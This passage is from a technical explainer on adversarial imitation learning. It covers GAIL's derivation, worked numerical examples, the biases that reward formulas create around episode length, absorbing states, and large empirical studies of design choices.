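Ho and Ermon worked out which policy results from learning a reward in this way and then optimising it. They allowed any function of state and action, with a penalty $\psi$ to discourage overfitting. Their formula uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

$$\tilde\pi = \arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})$$

$$\psi^*(x) = \max_c \Big[\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big]$$

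The difference $\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}$ is how much more or less often the learner visits each state-action pair than the demonstrator does. For the trainee who crossed the bridge one morning in five while the courier never did, the entries were +0.20 and −0.20 for the choice at the depot, and +0.18 and −0.18 for driving on. Multiplying each entry by its cost under a function $c$ and summing gives the learner's extra cost compared with the demonstrator. $\psi^*$ is therefore the largest value, over all cost functions, of this extra cost minus the penalty for using that function. The term $-H(\pi)$ favours policies that randomise.

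Different penalties give different imitation methods. With no penalty, scaling up the costs can make the extra cost of any mismatch arbitrarily large, so the policy must match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. If each cost must lie between −1 and 1, the worst case is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, which is 0.76 for the trainee. If the costs must be weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the worst case is the distance between the two sets of feature expectations, which makes apprenticeship learning a special case.

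The learned cost is a dual variable in an optimisation problem. Exact imitation requires the learner to visit each state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does, and the cost of each pair is the penalty for violating that constraint. Older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms are slow because they solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the costs. The costs only have to make the learner's behaviour match the demonstrator's, so they need not represent the demonstrator's reasons for that behaviour.

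Exact matching is useless with real recordings because most state-action pairs never appear in a finite sample, and the learner would have to avoid every missing pair. Restricting the costs to a few features can be too loose, because the features may not capture what distinguishes the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon designed a penalty between these extremes. It allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and it depends on the costs the function assigns to the demonstrator's recorded pairs.

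### GAIL, step by step

Under this penalty, finding the worst-case cost is the same problem as training a classifier. The result is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL):

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The first two terms are high when $D$ classifies both kinds of pair correctly. For the best possible discriminator, they equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to constants. Generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier of real and generated images, have the same structure.

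Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise its output on the learner's pairs and lower it on the demonstrator's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\ln D(s,a)$, which is high when the pair looks like the demonstrator's.
4. Improve the policy with a step of reinforcement learning on this reward.

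Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the last step. TRPO limits how much the policy can change in each update, because the estimates that guide the update are noisy.

This numerical example of one discriminator update uses only the choice at the depot. The courier always picks the river road, and the trainee picks it 80 per cent of the time. The discriminator has one adjustable score for each road, and $D = 1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$. Both scores start at 0, so for each road $D = 0.5$ and the reward is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69.

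The gradient for each score is the trainee's share of trips times $(1 - D)$, minus the courier's share times $D$. For the river road this is 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1. For the bridge it is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0 × 0.5 = 0.1. A step of size 2 gives:

| Road | Gradient | New score | New $D$ | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

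The reward for the river road is now 0.20 higher than for the bridge, so the next policy step makes the trainee choose it more than 80 per cent of the time. If the discriminator were fully trained before the policy changed, $D$ would be 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for the river road, giving a reward of 0.81, and would approach 1 for the bridge, giving a reward of almost 0. Once the trainee always takes the river road, the best $D$ there is 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two drivers. This is one reason the discriminator is a poor record of the courier's goal.

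Unlike cloning, GAIL updates its policy using the rewards from the rest of the episode as well as the present action, so an action can score badly because of where it leads. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives a small example in which the recordings miss a possible first state. Cloning has to guess the action there, and its expected loss is 0.5. A learner that matches the demonstrator's state-action distribution at every step has zero loss, because the wrong action can lead to a dead end that the demonstrator never enters, which would create a mismatch at the second step.

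### GAIL's original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a humanoid figure with 17 controls. The demonstrations came from policies trained with TRPO on the true reward, and each trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning that used neural-network policies. The first, feature matching, uses Abbeel and Ng's class of costs, and the second, a game-theoretic version, minimises the worst excess cost on any single feature.

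| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

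GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance in nearly every setting. Cloning caught up on some tasks when it had more data, scoring 3,719 on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, but on Humanoid it scored only 5,661 even with 240. The apprenticeship methods did well on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant, probably because their fixed features could not capture the demonstrator's behaviour.

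The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11. GAIL scored −67, worse than a random policy's −43. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. Even with 18 demonstrations, cloning stayed slightly ahead.

Ho and Ermon's detailed scores on the three classic control tasks show ties on Cartpole and feature matching slightly ahead of GAIL in a few other cases, although they write that GAIL always did best. Those leads are much smaller than the spread between runs. The scores on the large tasks should be read with more caution, because each comes from 50 runs of a single trained policy and so doesn't show how much the result would vary if the policy were trained again. Cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations and 1,264 with 18, which suggests that the result could vary a lot.

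GAIL needed few demonstrations but a great deal of interaction with the environment. On HalfCheetah it learned from about 200 recorded state-action pairs but generated 25 million of its own. On Humanoid the figures were about 4,000 and 75 million. Ho and Ermon found this amount of interaction comparable to what TRPO needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. It may be acceptable in a simulator, but a courier's trainee could not make millions of trial deliveries.

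### Other things to match

GAIL requires a record of the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't contain. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) replaces the state-action pair with a transition, a pair of successive states. The discriminator judges whether a transition looks like one the demonstrator would have produced. Matching single states would be too weak for repetitive tasks. A van that circles four stops clockwise visits the same places as one that circles them anticlockwise, but the moves between stops are different. Two policies can still produce identical transitions through different actions, which Torabi and colleagues accept because they care about the effect on the world.

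On four simulated tasks, Torabi and colleagues' method did about as well as GAIL, although GAIL was also given the demonstrator's actions. It usually beat two other ways of learning without actions by a wide margin. One of these infers the missing actions and then clones them, and it did well only on the simplest balancing task. When given raw images instead of joint positions and speeds, Torabi and colleagues' learner fell short of the demonstrator. But it matched a policy that TRPO had trained on the same kind of images with the true reward, so the shortfall may come from the images rather than the imitation method.

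A more recent version replaces the learned policy with a planner. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns a reward from recordings without actions while improving an agent that plans ahead with that reward. They tested it in simulation and in real-world navigation, sometimes using a single demonstration.

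Other methods leave the recordings unchanged but replace the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another measure of mismatch. Ho and Ermon showed how to turn any strictly decreasing convex classification loss into a penalty on costs, and each loss gives its own divergence.

Moment matching, the framework of Swamy and colleagues, is more general still. An adversary picks a function from some class, and the learner tries to match that function's average under the demonstrator's behaviour. If the functions are possible rewards, this is the game described above. They can also be possible value functions, as in OVI, the query-based method from Viano and colleagues described earlier. Viano and colleagues also proved that being able to represent the true reward is not generally enough to learn tasks of more than one step, even with queries.

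Some methods drop the adversary. In the soft-optimal formula, the function $Q$ determines the policy. It also determines the reward, because $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state. IQ-Learn (2021) therefore learns only $Q$, in place of a separate policy and discriminator. Its successor LS-IQ (2023) penalises the squared reward on a mixture of the demonstrator's and the learner's state-action pairs. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) links that penalty to bounded rewards and more stable training.

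### What regularisation buys

Cloning and adversarial imitation are more closely related than their algorithms suggest. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that, with unlimited data, the min-max problem with an entropy bonus that underlies GAIL has the same solution as minimising the log loss over all policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class. Cloning can be written in the same form. A policy is soft-optimal if the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under that policy, because the reward and the entropy bonus then cancel out on average.

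An adversarial learner can therefore benefit from a restriction that cloning doesn't have. Its policy must be a plausible way to pursue some reward in the class, over the whole episode and in the actual environment. When the class is small, this rules out most policies.

With limited data, the two methods treat luck differently. Suppose the traffic lights happened to favour the courier during the recorded month. Cloning ignores this, since it scores only the courier's choices in the states that came up. The min-max method matches how often the courier visited each state, so it partly attributes the effects of the lucky lights to the courier's driving. If the environment has no randomness, the two solutions are identical.

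For rewards that are linear in a set of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that the excess KL divergence between whole trajectories falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The result holds even if no reward in the class fits the demonstrator perfectly. However, KL divergence generally limits the loss of reward only through its square root, so a divergence of 0.01 is compatible with losing about 7 per cent of the largest possible reward.

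Zhou and colleagues extended the fast rate to learners that practise in an unknown environment. Their algorithm penalises both large rewards and policies that stray from a reference policy. With $K$ practice episodes and $N$ demonstrations, its error is of order $1/K + 1/N$, even if the demonstrator randomises.

A penalty on squared rewards can help because it shrinks the effect of small sampling errors. Suppose sampling error makes the learner appear to visit some state 0.1 too often. If the reward can be anything between −1 and 1, the adversary picks an extreme value and the apparent gap is 0.1. With a penalty of half the squared reward, the adversary maximises $0.1r - r^2/2$, which peaks at $r = 0.1$ and gives a gap of 0.005. For small errors, the gap is now proportional to the square of the error.

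But this also changes what the error measures. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee covers the gap with both penalties included at fixed strengths, not the plain difference in reward between demonstrator and learner. As they point out, it therefore doesn't contradict the slower rates known for ordinary imitation.

### Why a good starting policy is not enough

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would greatly reduce the practice needed. Researchers who tried it mostly found little benefit, because the policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the reward. A cloned policy begins near the demonstrator's, but the initial reward is random, so the first updates push a good policy in arbitrary directions. In the paper's bound, cloning shrinks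 the term for the initial policy error but leaves a term for the initial reward's error in estimating the demonstrator's advantage over the starting policy.

Their remedy is to take the initial reward from the clone as well: $r(s,a) = \ln \pi_{BC}(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_{BC}$ is the cloned policy. This works if the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the true reward $r^*$. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the formula for soft-optimal policies then gives

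$$\ln \pi_E(a \mid s) = r^*(s,a) - V(s) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Over an episode, the $V$ terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The difference in total reward between any two policies is therefore the same under the log-probabilities as under the true reward. The learner gets a useful reward without identifying which of the many equivalent rewards is the demonstrator's.

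A clone drifts off course when it runs. Xu and colleagues argue that this matters little here, because the reward depends only on the clone's evaluations of single actions, and these are accurate near the demonstrator's states. But their bound contains a factor for how much more often the clone visits any state than the demonstrator does, and this factor is very large if the clone drifts into states the demonstrator rarely visits. The guarantee also covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions.

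On eight simulated control tasks, starting from a cloned policy alone took about as much practice as starting from scratch, and training was unstable on two tasks. Starting with both a cloned policy and the matching reward was faster and steadier. It equalled or beat earlier adversarial methods on all eight tasks, with three training runs per task.

### Demonstrations against practice

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study how far practice can make up for missing demonstrations. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, uses demonstrations to find rewards that distinguish the demonstrator from the learner, and practice to learn how the environment responds to actions. In each round, it keeps every model of the environment that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then follows the policy with the highest predicted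 reward under any of these models, which leads it to explore where the models' predictions differ.

If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the learner may fall short by $\epsilon$, the leading terms are:

| | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Cloning, demonstrator randomises | $\sigma^2 \ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / \epsilon^2$ |
| Cloning, deterministic demonstrator | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert / \epsilon$ |
| MB-AIL, anything random | $\sigma^2 \ln\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert / \epsilon^2$ |
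| MB-AIL, nothing random | $\ln\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert / \epsilon$ |

Here $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ and $\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward. The cloning figures come from Foster and colleagues.

Adversarial imitation works better when few rewards are plausible. If there is only one candidate, the learner already knows the goal and needs no demonstrations. Cloning works better when the demonstrator follows a simple, deterministic rule in an unpredictable environment. A driver who always turns left at the church is easy to copy in any traffic, but estimating how often that driver ends up in each traffic jam takes many mornings. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, $1/\epsilon$ is 100 and $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000, before the other factors are included.

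Practice cannot fully replace demonstrations. Li and colleagues constructed problems in which any method, with or without practice, needs on the order of $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations. MB-AIL also needs close to the minimum amount of practice when demonstrations are scarce. These guarantees assume that the learner's candidates include both the true reward and the true dynamics of the environment. Because they include the assumption about dynamics, they do not contradict Viano and colleagues' finding that representing the reward alone is not enough.

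Li and colleagues also compared a neural-network version of MB-AIL with cloning and GAIL, giving each 64 demonstrations. On Hopper, where the demonstrator scored 3,609, cloning scored 2,857, GAIL 3,212 and MB-AIL 3,451. The differences were far larger on Humanoid, where the demonstrator scored 5,885, cloning 343, GAIL 1,614 and MB-AIL 5,816. GAIL had matched its demonstrator on Humanoid in Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments, which used a different demonstrator and set-up.

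## Which design choices decide whether adversarial imitation works

Anyone implementing GAIL must choose the reinforcement learning algorithm, the size of each network, the scaling of the inputs, and the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, confirmed that results are highly sensitive to such details. A new method can therefore beat an old one because of its implementation rather than its main idea.

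In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest controlled study of these design choices. They built one learner with more than 50 adjustable settings and used it to train over 500,000 agents.

### How the study worked

Five of the ten tasks use simulated walking or running robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The other five use a simulated five-fingered hand that must turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Door opening and hammering each count as two tasks, one with demonstrations from a trained policy and one with recordings of a person. Every task came with 11 demonstrations, but the learner saw only every 20th state-action pair.

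Orsini and colleagues drew 12,083 configurations per task, choosing each setting independently at random. They then removed the options that had clearly done badly and drew another 25,334 per task from the remaining options. Varying all the settings at once matters because they interact, so changing one while holding the rest fixed can give a misleading answer.

They tested each agent ten times during training, over 50 episodes each time, and averaged the ten scores, so an agent that learned quickly scored higher. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the demonstrator. For each option, they reported the score that only 5 per cent of the configurations using it exceeded. A practitioner who chose that option, tried 13 random configurations of everything else and kept the best could expect roughly this score, because the chance that all 13 fall below it is $0.95^{13}$, or about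 a half.

The pruning made a large difference. The table gives the score at the end of training that one configuration in ten exceeded.

| Task | First sweep | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Hammer, trained demonstrator | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| Hammer, human demonstrator | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Door, human demonstrator | 0.07 | 0.25 |

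In Orsini and colleagues' first sweep, nine out of ten configurations learned almost nothing on Humanoid, although they had chosen sensible ranges for every setting. The same family of algorithms did far better after they dropped one reinforcement learning algorithm, one reward formula, the smallest networks for estimating future reward and the most extreme discount factors.

All of these scores use the task's true reward. Someone who has only demonstrations could not tune a learner this way, so the results show what adversarial imitation can achieve when that reward is available for tuning.

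### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Let $p$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator ($1 - D$ in the previous section's notation), and let $h = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$. Orsini and colleagues compared four formulas for turning $p$ into a reward. AIRL is a reward-learning method that a later section describes, and FAIRL is a variant of it.

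| Reward | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-p)$ (GAIL) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\ln p$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$ (AIRL) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| $-h\,e^{h}$ (FAIRL) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |

If all episodes have the same length, each formula makes the learner minimise a particular divergence from the demonstrator. But in many tasks an episode ends early when the robot falls or reaches its goal, and the usual convention gives zero reward after that. This gives the learner an incentive to prolong episodes if all rewards are positive and to end them early if all rewards are negative.

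Suppose the courier's trainee can also turn back from the river road to the depot. The courier leaves the depot and delivers, which takes two steps. The trainee leaves, turns back, leaves again and delivers, which takes four. Leaving the depot makes up half of each driver's steps, so $p = 0.5$ and GAIL's reward is 0.69. Delivering makes up half of the courier's steps but a quarter of the trainee's, so $p = 2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. The courier never turns back, so for that step $p = 0$ and the reward is 0. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the same structure.

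With a discount factor of 0.99, the courier's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The trainee's route earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44. Under the same rewards, a trainee who drove back and forth for ever and never delivered anything would earn about 34.8. (Kostrikov and colleagues used base-10 logarithms, which shrinks all the totals but doesn't change their order.)

This problem occurs over a wide range of discount factors. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, considered a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the demonstrator's action and nothing for any other. A learner then gets more discounted reward by alternating right and wrong actions just before the goal than by reaching it. This holds when the discount factor is above about 0.62, and in practice it is nearly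 always close to 1.

The formula $\ln p$ has the opposite fault and can favour ending the episode early. A learner that copies a ten-step delivery perfectly has $p = 0.5$ throughout and, without discounting, scores 10 × (−0.69) = −6.9. If it could end the episode at once by driving into a ditch, it would get a higher score, −4.6, even if the discriminator gave the crash only a 1 per cent chance of being the courier's behaviour.

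Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much a learner can achieve through this bias alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the learner received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did, and the demonstrations had no influence. On Hopper, where the episode ends if the robot falls over, it still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

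Some of GAIL's lead over cloning in its original results on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid may have come from a hidden bonus for staying upright, because episodes of those tasks end when the robot falls. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so the bonus cannot explain the lead there.

### Absorbing states

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator learn what being finished is worth. When an episode ends, the learner moves into an artificial "absorbing" state and stays there. An extra bit in the state description marks it, and the same state follows the end of every demonstration. If $r_{\text{abs}}$ is its learned reward, the last real step at time $T$ is now worth

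$$r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the courier example, both drivers now spend nearly all their time in the finished state, so $p$ there is close to 0.5 and each step earns 0.69. Because both records are now the same length, the discriminator can detect that the trainee leaves the depot twice as often as the courier does. For that step, $p$ falls to 1/3 and the reward to 0.41. Delivering has $p = 0.5$ and earns 0.69. The courier's route totals 69.0 and the trainee's 68.1, so the trainee no longer gains reward by turning back.

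The method also corrects the bias towards stopping early. A walking robot that falls over spends the rest of its time in a state that a competent demonstrator rarely or never enters, so the discriminator can penalise it.

In two simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, Kostrikov and colleagues found that GAIL's reward failed completely without absorbing states, even with 600 demonstrations, while their own method learned the tasks quickly. Orsini and colleagues saw the same bias in a larger study. On the five tasks with episodes of varying length, GAIL's reward did much better than the others without absorbing states, but it lost this advantage when they were added.

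When an episode can end in several ways, absorbing states can reward the learner for ending it the wrong way. In the example above, the finished state supplies 67.9 of the courier's 69.0 points, so a trainee who could end the morning by abandoning the van would collect nearly all of them. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, using three training runs per method. The table shows how often the learner succeeded.

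| Reward | Empty room | Four doors, one correct | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Fixed penalty, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Absorbing states | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative (AIRL's formula) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A fixed penalty was enough to solve the empty room without any imitation, because the goal was the only way out. With four doors, the learner that used absorbing states opened the correct one about as often as it would have by chance.

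Jena and colleagues recommend AIRL's reward formula, which can produce both rewards and penalties. They prove that it removes both biases, but the proof assumes a perfect discriminator whose rewards and penalties are equal in size. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that, under this formula, the discriminator easily recognises an unskilled learner early in training, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end its episodes early. In their comparison, Jena and colleagues used their own on-policy version of Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, although the original was designed to reuse old data.

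A simpler precaution is to make every episode the same length. *imitation* (2022), which describes an open-source library of these algorithms, advises against variable-length episodes in evaluations because they have confounded earlier results.

### Training the policy

An on-policy algorithm updates the policy with data from its current version and then discards that data, while an off-policy algorithm stores what the learner has done and keeps learning from it. In one of their clearest results about policy settings, Orsini and colleagues found that PPO, which is nearly on-policy, needed far more practice than three off-policy algorithms (SAC, TD3 and D4PG), which performed about as well as one another. In most tasks, it was best never to delete any stored data.

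Kostrikov and colleagues reported that training off-policy cut the amount of practice the learner needed by a factor of about ten on average. In theory, off-policy training needs a correction, because the discriminator compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. They left the correction out because it is hard to estimate, and the algorithm still worked well.

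The amount of practice needed has kept falling. In 2016, GAIL took about 75 million steps on Humanoid. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that their model-based method, MB-AIL, reached its best performance on Humanoid in about 90,000 steps, compared with about 220,000 for OPT-AIL, a recent method that doesn't learn a model of the environment. The demonstrators and set-ups differ, so the comparison with 2016 is only rough.

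Input scaling, which papers often mention only in passing, frequently mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Normalising the observations means shifting and rescaling each one (such as a joint angle or a speed) so that it averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Depending on the task, this could greatly improve or harm the learner's performance. It also mattered whether the averages came from the demonstrations or from the learner's own experience. Orsini and colleagues found no rule that worked everywhere, and they list the best normalisation setting only as dependent on the environment.

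Starting from a cloned policy helped very little in most tasks, because the untrained discriminator and critic (the network that estimates future reward) quickly degraded the policy. Xu and colleagues later addressed this by initialising the reward as well.

Mixing demonstrations into the learner's own training data also did little to help. This is common practice in tasks where the learner seldom reaches the true reward. In adversarial imitation, there is less to gain because the discriminator already gives feedback at every step. The discriminator may also overfit and assign too high a reward to the demonstrator's steps. On Humanoid, adding even one demonstrated step for every 256 of the learner's own clearly hurt performance.

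FAIRL's reward formula did much worse than the others in the first sweep, mostly with off-policy algorithms. Orsini and colleagues suspect its exponential term, which can produce enormous values. Capping the rewards helped considerably. With absorbing states enabled, AIRL's formula performed best on every task with a machine demonstrator, and $\ln p$ was only slightly behind.

### Restraining the discriminator

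On the walking tasks, the 11 thinned demonstrations contain roughly 550 state-action pairs. The discriminator, a neural network, can memorise that many and then use irrelevant details to tell the demonstrator's pairs from the learner's. The learner then gets a poor score whether or not its behaviour has improved. Researchers therefore regularise the discriminator, limiting how closely it can fit the data.

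Several techniques came to imitation learning from image generation. A gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output between the two kinds of data. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer so that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. Orsini and colleagues compared these with two standard tools of supervised learning that they had not seen anyone use in adversarial imitation: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small.

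Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Dropout, weight decay and the gradient penalty were about equal and only slightly behind it. But dropout and weight decay had to be unusually strong. The best dropout rates switched off half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay was much stronger than is typical in supervised learning.

On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), the learner did very well with little or no regularisation. This contradicts earlier work by Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, who had tested a single configuration of the other settings and concluded that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, so a study of only the four easiest tasks would have missed most of its benefit.

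A low discriminator learning rate also acted as a regulariser. Without other regularisation, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate of 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. Discriminators with spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or a gradient penalty were much less sensitive to the rate. So a researcher who compared discriminators with and without a gradient penalty at an ordinary learning rate would have overestimated its benefit.

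Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results on all ten tasks. Discriminators that received only states did almost as well as those that also received actions.

### When a person gives the demonstrations

Most benchmark demonstrations come from policies trained with reinforcement learning, but Orsini and colleagues found that the best settings change when the demonstrator is a person.

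A person about to grasp a hammer may hold still for a second to think, so the recordings contain the same state many times with "do nothing" as the action and once with the grasp. People also handle the same situation differently on different occasions, and their next move can depend on earlier events as well as the present state.

The demonstrations also varied in length because the person decided when the task was done. Some ran past 200 steps, while every learner episode lasted exactly 200, so exact imitation may have been impossible. The next section covers this problem in general. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the person may have stopped slightly before that point. Some hammer demonstrations scored so low that they were probably failures.

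| | Trained demonstrator | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| Best discriminator input | Usually states and actions | States without actions |
| Benefit of regularisation | Smaller | Larger |
| Best discriminator | Larger, faster learning rate | Smaller, slower learning rate |

Orsini and colleagues offer explanations for the first two rows. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's formula minimises the KL divergence with the learner's distribution first, which is infinite if the learner ever does something the demonstrator never does. GAIL's formula minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded. When the learner cannot avoid some mismatch, a bounded penalty lets it tolerate the mismatch and continue with the rest of the task. Survival bias is an unlikely explanation because the learner's episodes all had the same length.

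A learner that has to fit a person's movement into 200 steps must perform it faster or slower than the person did. It can pass through the same positions, but its motor commands will differ, and a discriminator that takes those commands as input will score it lower as a result.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only the door and hammer tasks had usable human recordings (the pen data consisted of one very long trajectory), and Orsini and colleagues say it is hard to generalise from two environments. The scores also measure success at the task, not closeness to the person's behaviour. The best configuration on the human hammer task finished at 5.55, where 1 is the person's own level, so some settings may have ranked highly there because they let the learner outperform the person rather than imitate them well.

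Work outside adversarial imitation also suggests that methods should be tested separately on human data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, summarises the robomimic study, which compared six methods of learning from fixed datasets on eight robot manipulation tasks. Demonstration quality, algorithm design and training length all mattered, and low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee success at the task.

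### Adversarial methods against the alternatives

Orsini and colleagues compared adversarial learners only with one another. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tried to determine whether to use an adversarial learner at all by comparing seven methods, each with a tuning budget of 20 trials. Three were adversarial (GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL). The others were behavioural cloning and three methods that compute a reward without training a discriminator.

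GMMIL was the most successful of those three. It rewards a state-action pair for its average similarity to the demonstrator's pairs, and can also subtract its average similarity to the learner's own pairs. RED trains a network on the demonstrations and uses it to reward pairs that resemble them. DRIL trains many clones and rewards the learner for staying where the clones agree. The table shows average total reward over five training runs.

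| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

Cloning or GMMIL came first on every task, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank advise trying non-adversarial methods first. Training time also supports this advice for cloning, which took 18 seconds on Hopper, compared with about 44 minutes for GAIL. But GMMIL took nearly an hour and used 14.5 gigabytes of memory, around 25 times as much as GAIL.

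These scores are hard to reconcile with those of Orsini and colleagues, whose better configurations matched the demonstrator on all five walking and running tasks. Their way of judging options corresponds to about 13 random trials, fewer than Arulkumaran and Lillrank's 20, so the number of trials probably doesn't explain the difference. But the 13 trials came from ranges that Orsini and colleagues had already pruned by training more than 120,000 agents.

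Arulkumaran and Lillrank trained every policy except the clones with PPO, the algorithm that Orsini and colleagues dropped after the first sweep. They also left out absorbing states because they thought these matter mainly in goal-reaching tasks. They gave GAIL the AIRL reward formula, which produces mostly negative rewards for an unskilled learner and so encourages a robot to fall over early. GAIL scored 13 on Hopper, as you would expect if the robot fell almost immediately, but they didn't test this explanation.

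The demonstrations also differed. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used datasets of a million recorded steps and kept one step in 20, which left about 50,000 pairs, many times more than Orsini and colleagues' learners had. Cloning benefits most from extra data. The demonstrators were also only moderately skilled. On Walker2D, PPO trained on the true reward scored just 536, less than half the demonstrations' average, which limited what any method that depended on PPO could achieve there.

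Their advice is therefore sound for someone with many demonstrations and little time for tuning. It is weaker when demonstrations are scarce but the agent can easily get more practice, which is the case adversarial imitation was designed for.

### A reward formula found by search

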